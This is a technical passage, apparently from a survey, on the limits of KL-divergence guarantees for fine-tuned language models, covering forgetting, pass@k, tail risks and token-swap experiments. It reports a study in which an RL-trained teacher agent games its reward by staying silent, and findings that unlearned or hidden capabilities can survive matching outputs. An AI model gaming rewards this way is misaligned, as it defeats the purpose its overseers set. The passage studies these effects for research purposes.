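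The guarantee is correct here too, but it is too loose to be useful. The score has a range of $10 million, so Pinsker's inequality allows the expected cost to rise by about $700,000 per answer. If the damage has no upper limit, the score is unbounded and the guarantee doesn't apply, as in the heavy-tailed examples of Kwa and colleagues.

Even so, reverse KL restrains rare acts better than the alternatives. A forward KL of 0.01 nats would allow almost 10,000 disasters in a million answers, because it averages over the base model's answers, where the act almost never occurs. A limit on TV does not depend on the base rate at all. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a policy maximises a reward under a TV limit, only acts that maximise the reward become more probable. If such an act is harmful, it can become more common even when the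 base model would never do it, whereas a finite reverse KL would keep its probability at zero.

If an act is rare but possible under the base model, lowering its base rate only slowly reduces the rate that a KL limit allows after fine-tuning. With a base rate of one in a billion instead of one in a million, a limit of 0.01 nats still allows the act about 800 times in a million.

The base rate may itself be too high. Cohen and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate people will give some probability to actions those people would never take. Suppose the model takes one such action 0.5% of the time. The KL from the people to the model is only 0.005 nats. If fine-tuning leaves the model unchanged, its divergence from the base model is zero, but the reverse KL, from the model to the people, is infinite.

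Ordinary tests can miss such acts. If they occur in 1,600 of every million answers, a test with 1,000 answers has about a one in five chance of finding none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes sampling from a second model that produces harmful answers more often, then correcting for the difference in probability between the two models. This estimates a small rate with far fewer samples.

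### Many answers to one prompt

Divergences add up across independent answers, so a change that is negligible in one answer can decide the result when a user generates many and keeps the best.

*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose the base model solves a problem 2% of the time, and fine-tuning removes every right answer and rescales the probabilities of the rest. By a lemma of Lee, Park and colleagues, the reverse KL is then −ln 0.98, or about 0.02 nats. The success rate falls from 2% to zero with one answer, and from 99.4% to zero with 256 answers.

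An improvement on easier problems can hide this loss. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark are like the one above, and on the other half the success rate rises from 60% to 65%. Average accuracy then rises from 31% to 32.5%, and the average KL can be as low as 0.013 nats, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. The limit for single answers still holds, but it does not apply to pass@256.

A milder version of this pattern appears in real training. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL on mathematics problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass over the data, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

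By Pinsker's inequality, a fall of 4.6 percentage points in pass@256 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.0042 nats over 256 answers, which is less than 0.00002 nats per answer. Any divergence a developer measures is likely to be larger than that, so it could not rule out such a fall.

Researchers disagree about what the falls mean. *What Broke & Why* concludes that RL makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve but lets it solve essentially no new ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues, however, found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, though more became unsolvable, so a net fall can hide gains as well as losses. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

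The average log-ratio is a poor guide to pass@k because pass@k depends on which answers become very rare. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the *coverage profile*, the probability that an answer drawn from one distribution is at least N times rarer under another. They trained models on a graph reasoning task and compared them with the training data distribution. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL did. During training, KL kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse.

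### Long agent tasks

An agent usually needs most steps of a multi-step task to go right. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any step fails. If the base model succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time, it completes 90% of tasks. If fine-tuning lowers the success rate to 99% per step, it completes only 37%. Yet accuracy on single steps falls by less than one percentage point, and the reverse KL can be as low as 0.014 nats per step. By the chain rule, the divergence over the whole task is then 1.4 nats, and the guarantee should use this total.

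The divergence may also come almost entirely from one step. Suppose a chatbot has a 1% chance of opening a conversation with an empty reply, and after one empty reply it gives only empty replies. Training it to always start this way produces a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, however long the conversation lasts. Averaged over 1,000 replies, the divergence is 0.0046 nats per reply, although nearly all the replies have changed.

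Cohen, Bengio and colleagues observed something similar when they used RL to train an agent based on Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and an empty reply counted as neutral. With the KL divergence from the base model limited to 20 nats over the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The agent used much of this limit in the first few replies, after which silence had become likely under the base model as well. GPT-3.5 chose the base model's conversations over the agent's 89% of the time.

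When the researchers made the conversations longer but kept the same limit on total KL, empty replies were no less frequent, even though the average KL per token was lower. They conclude that developers should monitor total KL rather than KL per token. Their limits of 10 and 20 nats were far too high for Pinsker's inequality to rule anything out, so the result doesn't contradict the guarantee.

### Latent capability

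An *expected score* is the average grade of the answers a model now gives to a set of prompts. A *latent capability* is something the model could do after new prompting or further training. The KL divergence limits how much fine-tuning can change the expected score, but not how much it can change latent capabilities.

Prompts that use a new prompting technique are a special case of unmeasured prompts. Suppose a model solves a type of problem only when the prompt tells it to work step by step, and fine-tuning removes this ability. The divergence can be zero on prompts without that instruction, but measuring it on prompts with the instruction would reveal the loss.

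Models with the same outputs can still respond differently to further training, because their weights can differ. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on English and Korean text and an "oracle" on English alone. They then fine-tuned the first model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. The first model's outputs no longer showed any knowledge of Korean. But when both models were trained on Korean text for 500 steps, the first learned much faster than the oracle. A third model, trained from random weights to match the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The same thing happened with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

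A small change in outputs can also hide a loss in a model's ability to learn. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered a model's weights in a way that left its outputs almost unchanged and moved benchmark scores by no more than about a point. When the alteration was strong enough, later fine-tuning failed at every learning rate they tried. Their aim was to prevent misuse, and they prove that someone who knows the method can undo it by making the model larger. A developer who hopes to build on a fine-tuned model therefore cannot assume from matching outputs that it will learn as well as the original.

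### Large divergences without a loss of accuracy

A model can also diverge greatly from its base model in KL without losing accuracy. Suppose each answer to a mathematics problem contains 30 words with two possible spellings, British and American, and the base model chooses between them at random for each word. After fine-tuning, the model uses the British spelling 99% of the time. The reverse KL is 19 nats and the forward KL is 48 nats. TV is almost 1, since someone who reads an answer can nearly always tell which model wrote it. Accuracy doesn't change if the calculations stay the same.

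If the score depends only on the final number, a developer could instead measure the divergence between the two models' distributions of final numbers. The guarantee also applies to this divergence, which is zero in the spelling example. But the developer can't read the total probability of a final number directly from a model and has to estimate it from many answers.

Chen, Huang and colleagues found a similar gap between divergence and performance. In their graph task, the final KL divergence from the data distribution grew in proportion to the length of the answers, but coverage did not get worse and best-of-N sampling still worked. Rath (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, compared two ways of fine-tuning a model on school mathematics problems. The wording of correct solutions was 15% less varied after GRPO than after the other method, but neither model was consistently better at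 pass@8 or pass@32. Although Rath measured variety and not KL, the result shows that the distribution of correct answers can change without a clear effect on how many problems a model solves.

A model can keep its skills even when the KL divergence is high, but a low divergence guarantees that it keeps them only if the developer measures the divergence on the right prompts and over as many answers as the task requires.

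## Experiments on whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

Developers can rarely measure the divergence on every kind of prompt that matters. Shenfeld and colleagues propose measuring it on the new task's prompts instead. In their experiments, the forward KL on those prompts predicted how much a model forgot on other tasks, a relationship they call an "empirical forgetting law". Later experiments have given mixed results.

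### RL and SFT at the same accuracy

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with RL on three language tasks (mathematics, science questions and tool use) and a robot task. For RL on the language tasks, they used GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. For SFT on mathematics, they sampled up to 16 answers per question from DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, and kept one correct answer. The SFT answers to the science questions came from GPT-4o. The robot policy, OpenVLA 7B, learned to pick up a can in a simulator, and the researchers measured forgetting on opening and closing drawers.

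Forgetting depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills. With RL, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, those scores fell, most steeply in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp loss. In science and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their old skills at moderate accuracy on the new task but lost them quickly at high accuracy.

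The researchers then plotted forgetting against forward KL for the language models and fitted a quadratic curve, which accounts for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). They attribute the rest to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the deviations from the curve average zero. But deviations from a least-squares curve with a constant term always average zero, so this doesn't show that noise is the cause.

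### A toy task with many right answers

RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small task called ParityMNIST. A network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many distributions over answers are therefore equally accurate, as with most prompts to a language model.

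They first trained a three-layer network on 500 of these images and 500 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Then they fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured forgetting on the clothing. In RL, any digit of the right parity earned the reward. In SFT, the labels followed one of two arbitrary schemes. The first labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and the second picked 0 or 4 at random for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Each method had about 500 runs, counting versions saved during training.

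The two labelling schemes led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against forward KL, the runs from both schemes and from RL fell along the same curve. They tried other predictors in the same way:

| Quantity measured after fine-tuning | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
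| TV on the new task | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

They also tested the idea that RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights. In their runs, the weights seemed unchanged because bfloat16, a low-precision number format, rounds very small changes away. With 32-bit numbers, the trained models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse.

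### Why the law does not follow from Pinsker's inequality

In the toy task, the KL divergence measured on the digit images limits the change in scores on those images, but not on the clothing images. The earlier example, a model that keeps all its English answers and loses its French ones, would break the law completely, and no theorem about probability distributions rules it out. Conversely, a system that stored the two tasks separately could change all its answers about digits and none about clothing.

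A neural network uses the same weights for both tasks, so changing its outputs on one tends to change its outputs on the other, as in the spillover theorem of Awasthi and colleagues. The forgetting law is therefore a claim about how networks behave in training, and it could hold for only some kinds of training.

The result for TV also suggests that the proof does not explain the law. In the proof, a small KL limits how much a score can drop only because it limits TV. If the law held for that reason, TV should predict forgetting at least as well as KL does, but its R² was only 0.80.

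One possible reason is that TV levels off early. Suppose the base model gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2, and SFT teaches it to always answer 0. The table shows the divergence at two stages of training.

| Probability of each other even digit | TV | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 0.0001 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 5.76 |

Between the two stages, the weights keep changing, which may do further damage elsewhere. Forward KL nearly triples, while TV barely changes. TV's levelling off can only be part of the explanation, since reverse KL also levels off but predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL.

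### Changing the divergence directly

KL and forgetting could be correlated because longer or more aggressive training raises both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore changed the SFT labels so that the network could learn the task with as little divergence as possible. They drew the labels at random from what they call the *oracle* distribution. If the base model gives the even digits a total probability of 0.9 for an image of a 4, the oracle divides each of their probabilities by 0.9 and sets the probabilities of the odd digits to zero.

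SFT with oracle labels forgot less than RL did. A second network, trained by SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network, matched that network's accuracy on both tasks. So in the toy task, RL's advantage came from the distribution it arrived at.

These tests are good evidence that staying close to the base model reduces forgetting in the toy task. They don't show that forward KL is the measure of closeness that matters, because the oracle distribution also has the lowest reverse KL and the lowest TV of any distribution that is always right.

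The researchers also found that individual training steps that changed the KL on digits more tended to move the weights further in the direction that made the network worse at the clothing task.

### Why RL tends to stay close to the base model

To find out whether RL forgets less because it uses the model's own answers or because it learns from wrong ones, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the science questions with four methods:

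| Method | Source of answers | Learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | The current model | No |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes |
| SFT | Other models | No |

At the same accuracy, the two methods that used the current model's answers had a smaller KL divergence and forgot less. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

In their theoretical explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues describe RL with a right-or-wrong reward as repeating two steps:

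1. Sample answers from the current model and keep the right ones.
2. Fit the model to the answers that remain.

They prove that, under certain conditions, this procedure converges to the fully accurate policy with the lowest reverse KL, even without a penalty. One condition is that the possible policies form an *exponential family* of distributions, which they acknowledge is generally not true of the policies a neural network can represent. Another is that the errors in the fitting step add up to a finite total over the whole run.

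Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't have to meet the second condition, because it takes only one small step before sampling again. Suppose the base model gives two right answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong one 0.2. The closest fully accurate policy gives the right answers 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 1. If training can adjust each answer's logit (the raw score behind its probability) separately, a policy-gradient step raises each right answer's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the more likely answer gains faster and the ratio rises above 3 to 1. RL can therefore end up further from the base model than the theorem suggests.

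### Training on the model's own answers is not enough

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, studied *self-distillation policy optimization* (SDPO), which uses answers from the current model but can still make it forget a great deal. The model answers a question, and a teacher evaluates each token of the answer. The teacher is a copy of the model that also sees extra information, such as a correct solution. Training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

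They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. In the first stage, SDPO with a fixed teacher raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 33% to 56%, compared with 45% for GRPO. After all four stages, SDPO's mathematics accuracy had fallen to 34%, and its accuracy on tool use was 10%, down from 49% before any training. When the teacher instead moved 5% of the way towards the current model at each step, SDPO's accuracy fell to almost zero after the third stage. GRPO finished with higher accuracy than the original model in every category.

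Wang and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of KL. A teacher that has seen a solution may assign more probability to answers with the same wording or format, even though many other answers are just as good. This changes the relative probabilities of correct answers. Among policies with the teacher's success rate, the one closest to the base model would keep those relative probabilities unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove that the teacher's reverse KL from the base model exceeds the minimum for that success rate by exactly the KL divergence between the teacher and this closest policy.

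This shows why SDPO may diverge further than necessary, but the step from extra KL to extra forgetting assumes the forgetting law. The experiment measured changes in the weights and in numerical representations of the answers, so it doesn't test whether output KL predicted forgetting. SDPO also ran at ten times GRPO's learning rate, which could account for some of the difference.

### A theory of forgetting in mixtures

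Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, connect forgetting to the direction of the KL divergence. In their model, a share β of the outputs comes from an old distribution p_old and the rest from a new one, p_new. Both distributions are already correct, and training only has to set β. SFT on new data minimises KL(p_new‖q), where q is the model's mixture. If the old and new outputs don't overlap, this is

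KL(p_new‖q) = ln[1/(1 − β)]

The loss is 0.69 nats at β = 0.5 and falls to zero only when β falls to zero. The old behaviour disappears even though the model could represent it perfectly.

The RL objective is to minimise KL(q‖p_target), where old outputs make up a share α of the target. The minimum is at β = α, where β is the share of old outputs in the model q. If the old and new distributions are normal with the same spread, the gradient on an old component that is already correct shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between the two means.

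The comparison changes both the direction of the KL and the target. In this model, whether the old behaviour is kept depends on whether the target includes it. SFT also keeps the old behaviour if the data contain it, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that adding a share λ of old examples gives β = λ. Reverse KL towards the new distribution alone has its minimum at β = 0.

The divergences here are between the model and its training target, so the theory doesn't test a law about divergence from the base model. It also has no prompts. In a language model, an old skill and a new one usually apply to different prompts, so the model doesn't have to take probability from one to give it to the other. The mixture better describes two ways of answering the same prompt.

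In the reverse-KL case, old examples instead make it less likely that a batch contains only new behaviour. When the old behaviour makes up 1% of the model's outputs (β = 1%), a batch of 64 samples from the model contains no old output 53% of the time, and such a batch can push the model towards producing only the new behaviour. If each sample has a 5% chance of coming from old data, this share falls to 2%. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show how to reweight the samples so that the average update stays the same.

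### More comparisons of SFT and RL

Khan and colleagues found a large gap between SFT and RL in other models. For SFT, they used correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested their own method, TMS, which saves ten versions of the model during an ordinary SFT run and samples answers from each. A fresh copy of the base model then trains on about three quarters sampled answers and one quarter original ones. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, which was not part of the training.

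| Training | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 66.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| SFT on the larger model's answers | 42.3% | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| SFT on the base model's own answers | 51.4% | 51.8% | 64.2% |
| REINFORCE | 63.8% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| GRPO | 66.7% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| TMS | 65.4% | 79.2% | 83.1% |

GRPO achieved this while performing at least as well as SFT on the MATH benchmark, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 63.5% with GRPO and 62.4% with SFT. SFT on the base model's own answers still caused heavy forgetting, perhaps because the researchers sampled those answers only once. As the model changes during training, a fixed set of answers becomes less like what it would produce.

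Khan and colleagues also plotted forgetting against KL from the base model and describe a strong monotonic relationship. The SFT methods had high KL and forgot a lot, while GRPO and TMS were low on both. They give no R² for the plot, and they describe the prompts used to measure KL once as new-task prompts and once as evaluation prompts. If these are the prompts on which they measured forgetting, Pinsker's inequality already limits how much a model with low KL can forget, so the plot does not test the law.

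They propose a second predictor, the model's loss on reference answers to new problems from the training task. They say forgetting starts when this loss begins to rise. Their figures for SFT on MATH don't fit this well. The loss fell from 1.88 to 0.44 over the first 1,000 steps, then rose to 0.98 by step 5,000. ARC-Challenge accuracy fell from 66.9% to 52.3% by step 1,000 and to 45.2% by step 5,000, so two thirds of the drop came while the loss was still falling.

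### Contrary evidence from training on documents

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the law on models that learned new facts from two collections of documents. One had 5,000 invented news articles that contradict the models' existing knowledge, and the other had 3,226 biomedical texts. The researchers fine-tuned the models with several methods and measured the KL per token between the original and fine-tuned models on the training data. They then correlated this KL with forgetting on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and on hard mathematics problems.

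| Model | Documents | Correlation with forgetting, IFEval | Correlation with forgetting, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the news articles, a higher KL went with more forgetting. On the biomedical texts, it went with less in three of four cases.

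Each correlation comes from only six runs, which Padmanabhan and colleagues note as a limitation. With six runs, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.55 is −0.94 to +0.47. These results can't establish that the relationship is negative on biomedical texts, but they are hard to reconcile with a relationship as strong as the one in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, where an R² of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84.

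This test also used a different KL from the one in the law. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured KL on the tokens of documents, which neither model wrote, while the law's forward KL is an average over the base model's answers. The law may fail for this kind of training, or the KL on documents may be a poor substitute for the KL on answers. Either way, a developer who trains on documents can't rely on the KL on documents to predict forgetting, even though it is the easiest to measure.

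### A larger divergence with less forgetting

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case where the model with the larger KL from the base model forgot less. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained the resulting model further with RL. The RL model had the larger KL but did better on the old benchmarks than the SFT model.

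This comparison does not contradict Pinsker's inequality, which allows a large divergence without any loss. It also does not directly test the forgetting law, because it measures KL on the old tasks' prompts and the law uses the new task's prompts. The order of training matters too, because the RL model started from a model that had already forgotten something and may have recovered part of it. The comparison covers one base model, and the paper gives neither the KL values nor the benchmark scores behind it.

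Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that forgetting depends on whether training preserves the model's internal *circuits*, the components that produce a given behaviour. In the base model, they found that 297 of the 576 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, mattered for chemistry questions. The RL model's circuit kept 68% of these heads and the SFT model's kept 52%.

The same number of heads chosen at random would share about 51% with the base circuit for RL and 46% for SFT, so the SFT figure is only slightly above chance. The circuits are also for the new task, so testing whether RL preserved the heads behind the forgotten skills would require a separate measurement on those skills.

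### Confounding, learning rates and model size

A high R² across pooled runs can come entirely from a difference between methods. Suppose RL runs all have a low KL and lose 1 point on average (standard deviation 1), while SFT runs all have a high KL and lose 6 points on average (standard deviation 2). With equal numbers of runs, the R² is 0.71, even though KL does not predict forgetting within either method. Any other difference between RL and SFT would predict forgetting as well as KL does in such data.

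The toy experiment is stronger on this point, because runs with two sets of SFT labels and many learning rates followed the same curve as RL. Its 500 runs per method include several checkpoints from the same training run, so they are not all independent. Still, changes in the weights also grow as training goes on, yet they predicted forgetting much less well than KL did, so KL must capture more than the length of training.

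The learning rate can affect forgetting as much as the choice of method does. Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on the news articles. At the learning rate that was best for learning the news, the model answered 40.9% of questions about the news correctly, but its mathematics score fell from 49.9% to 24.5%. At another learning rate, it answered 36.3% correctly and its mathematics score fell only to 45.2%. Khan and colleagues list a single learning rate for each model, so their table may exaggerate how much forgetting SFT has to cause. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they varied the settings of both methods.

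All of these language models are small by current standards. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the SFT runs on science questions with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off as with 3 billion, but their RL comparison for language used only the smallest model. They say it is unknown whether the law holds for frontier models. In Khan and colleagues' runs, SFT lowered the ARC-Challenge score of the 8-billion-parameter model more than that of the 1.5-billion-parameter one, though the two models' learning rates differed by a factor of 20.

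### Which skills a model loses

A single KL value can at best predict how much a model forgets overall, not which skills it loses. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the skills that had improved most when developers turned the pretrained models into assistants, which were instruction following, mathematics and programming, also fell most in later fine-tuning. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth, Qwen3-8B. The gain and the loss are both calculated from the assistant model's score, which creates some correlation by itself. But the gains were as large as 70 points, so noise in that score is unlikely to explain the pattern.

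Wang and colleagues found that forgetting also depends on how similar a benchmark is to the training task. SDPO mostly improved scores on benchmarks very close to the training task or very far from it, and the largest losses were in between. Training on mathematics with a fixed teacher lowered accuracy on logic puzzles from 82% to 75% but raised accuracy on a tool-use test from 49% to 52%. Both changes occurred in the same fine-tuned model, so the KL on the mathematics prompts was the same for both.

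## Experiments that swap tokens between the base and the fine-tuned model

An average divergence doesn't show which token choices changed or whether those changes affect a score. Researchers can test this by having the base and fine-tuned models write one answer together. One model chooses most of the tokens, and the other chooses those where the two disagree strongly. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to models trained with RL on mathematics. A few dozen tokens per answer from the other model were enough to triple a base model's score or to cancel its RL-trained version's entire gain.

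### Most token positions barely change

Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it by reinforcement learning (RL), one with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, a more conservative GRPO recipe. They compared each RL model's next-token distribution with the base model's at every position in the RL model's answers to the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024.

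Their measure was the *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence*, the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

They preferred it to KL because it is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), so a few extreme tokens can't dominate an average. It also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability, which happens often with the top-p sampling used in the experiments. At each position, the program kept only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 70%, and rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1.

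The JS divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Larger changes were most common near the start of an answer. Even where the changes were larger, RL mostly promoted tokens that were already likely under the base model. Where the JS divergence was above 0.1, the RL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

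A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with SFT on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1 diverged from the base model at many more positions than the RL model did, and throughout the answer. SFT also moved the weights 2.4 times as far as RL did. But the SFT model learned from another model's answers, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the training method and how much from the data.

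Truncated sampling can hide a change. Suppose the base model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.72 and the RL model gives the same token 0.99. Truncation leaves only that token in both distributions, so their JS divergence is zero, although the reverse KL between the full distributions is at least 0.28 nats. Meng and colleagues repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and still found almost no change at most positions. But by the chain rule, changes too small to notice at any one position can add up to a large KL divergence over the whole answer.

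### Swaps in both directions

To find out whether the few large changes matter, Meng and colleagues generated new answers as follows:

1. Compute both models' next-token distributions for the text so far.
2. If their JS divergence exceeds a threshold, draw the next token from the second model. Otherwise, draw it from the main model.
3. Add the token to the text and repeat.
4. After a set number of draws from the second model, let the main model finish the answer alone.

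In the forward direction, the base model is the main model and receives tokens from the RL model, and in the reverse direction the roles are reversed. The table leaves out draws where the second model picked the same token as the main one. Accuracy is an average over 32 answers per problem.

| Problems | RL recipe | Tokens inserted | Changed tokens per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
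| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RL into base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base into RL | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RL into base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base into RL | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RL into base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base into RL | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | below 4% |
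| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RL into base | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base into RL | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | below 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single token was decisive on average. Inserting DAPO tokens at random positions raised accuracy much more slowly, so position mattered. Most of the base tokens that ruined the RL model's answers looked like reasonable choices.

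With a threshold of zero and no limit on swaps, the mixed answers would follow the RL model's distribution exactly. The base model was therefore certain to reach the RL model's score at some threshold, and the finding is that it needed few swaps to do so. The number of swaps depends on the threshold, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 across these experiments.

A theorem in the same paper limits how far the mixed answers can be from the second model's. If the rule swaps a token whenever the KL divergence at that position exceeds ε, then the KL over whole answers is at most ε times the average number of unswapped tokens. For ε = 0.03 and 900 unswapped tokens, this is 27 nats, so Pinsker's inequality gives a vacuous bound on total-variation distance. The mixed answers recovered the RL model's score in experiments, but the theory didn't guarantee that they would.

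### The smallest divergence that allows a tripled score

The two-outcome bound gives the smallest reverse KL that could accompany SimpleRL's gain on AIME 2024, from 8.23% to 25.52%:

kl(0.2552, 0.0823) = 0.2552 ln(0.2552/0.0823) + 0.7448 ln(0.7448/0.9177) ≈ 0.133 nats

If 38 tokens are 3.9% of an answer, the answer has about 1,000 tokens, and the minimum KL divergence is about 0.00013 nats per token. For DAPO's larger gain, the minimum is 0.48 nats per answer. Its mixed answers had about 3,600 tokens, so the minimum per token is again about 0.00013 nats.

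A very small average divergence per token is therefore compatible with either a tripled score or a large drop in score. A fall from 25.5% to 8.2% needs a reverse KL of only 0.098 nats, and at 0.133 nats a model that scored 90% could fall to about 72%.

The gain requires a KL of at least 0.133 nats. The actual KL over whole answers was almost certainly much larger, but Meng and colleagues don't report it. The minimum assumes that accuracy rose from 8.2% to 25.5% on every problem and that nothing else about the answers changed. If five of the 30 problems had instead gone from 1% to 100%, average accuracy would have risen by a similar 16.5 points, but the average KL would have been at least 0.77 nats.

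The swap counts suggest a still larger figure. The forward SimpleRL experiment drew about 75 tokens per answer from the RL model, including draws that changed nothing, each at a position with a JS divergence above 0.03. The JS divergence is at most a quarter of the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, so each position adds more than 0.12 nats to that sum, and all 75 add more than 9 nats. This estimate is rough because it uses truncated distributions and text that the two models wrote together. But it suggests that the KL divergence between these models is probably several nats per answer, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to limit the change in accuracy.

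### Swaps in other models

The shares of 83% and 98% were measured on text that the RL models wrote, and the base and RL models might differ more often on text that the base model wrote. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, checked this on the base models' answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In four pairs of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the two models' most likely next tokens differed at only 1% to 4% of positions.

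Akgül and colleagues then inserted the RL model's first choice at every position where the two models disagreed and matched its accuracy exactly. This was guaranteed because both models decoded greedily, so the swaps reproduced the RL model's answer word for word. In a more informative test, they inserted the RL model's first choice only where the base model was very uncertain, which affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. This matched the RL model's accuracy in one pair of models and came close in another. Inserting random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens did not help.

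Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided the problem with greedy decoding by letting the base model sample its own tokens wherever both models had the same most likely next token. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a GRPO-trained version of it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

| How the answers were generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
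| The same, with the base model's first choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| RL model's first choice at disagreements (about 4% of tokens) | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

The swaps recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL (95% confidence interval, 77% to 109%). Most of the inserted tokens the researchers examined were ordinary words. Reflective words such as "Wait" helped only in the right places, and inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%. The base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, so differences of a point or two in the table may be noise.

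A few swaps can change the whole answer. In this experiment, they increased the average answer length from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the RL model's 6,504.

The "Alright" test also shows how far the actual divergence can exceed the minimum. A rise from 10.0% to 13.2% requires a reverse KL of at least 0.005 nats. If the base model starts its replies with "Alright" 1% of the time, forcing that word produces a reverse KL of 4.6 nats, as in the earlier empty-reply example.

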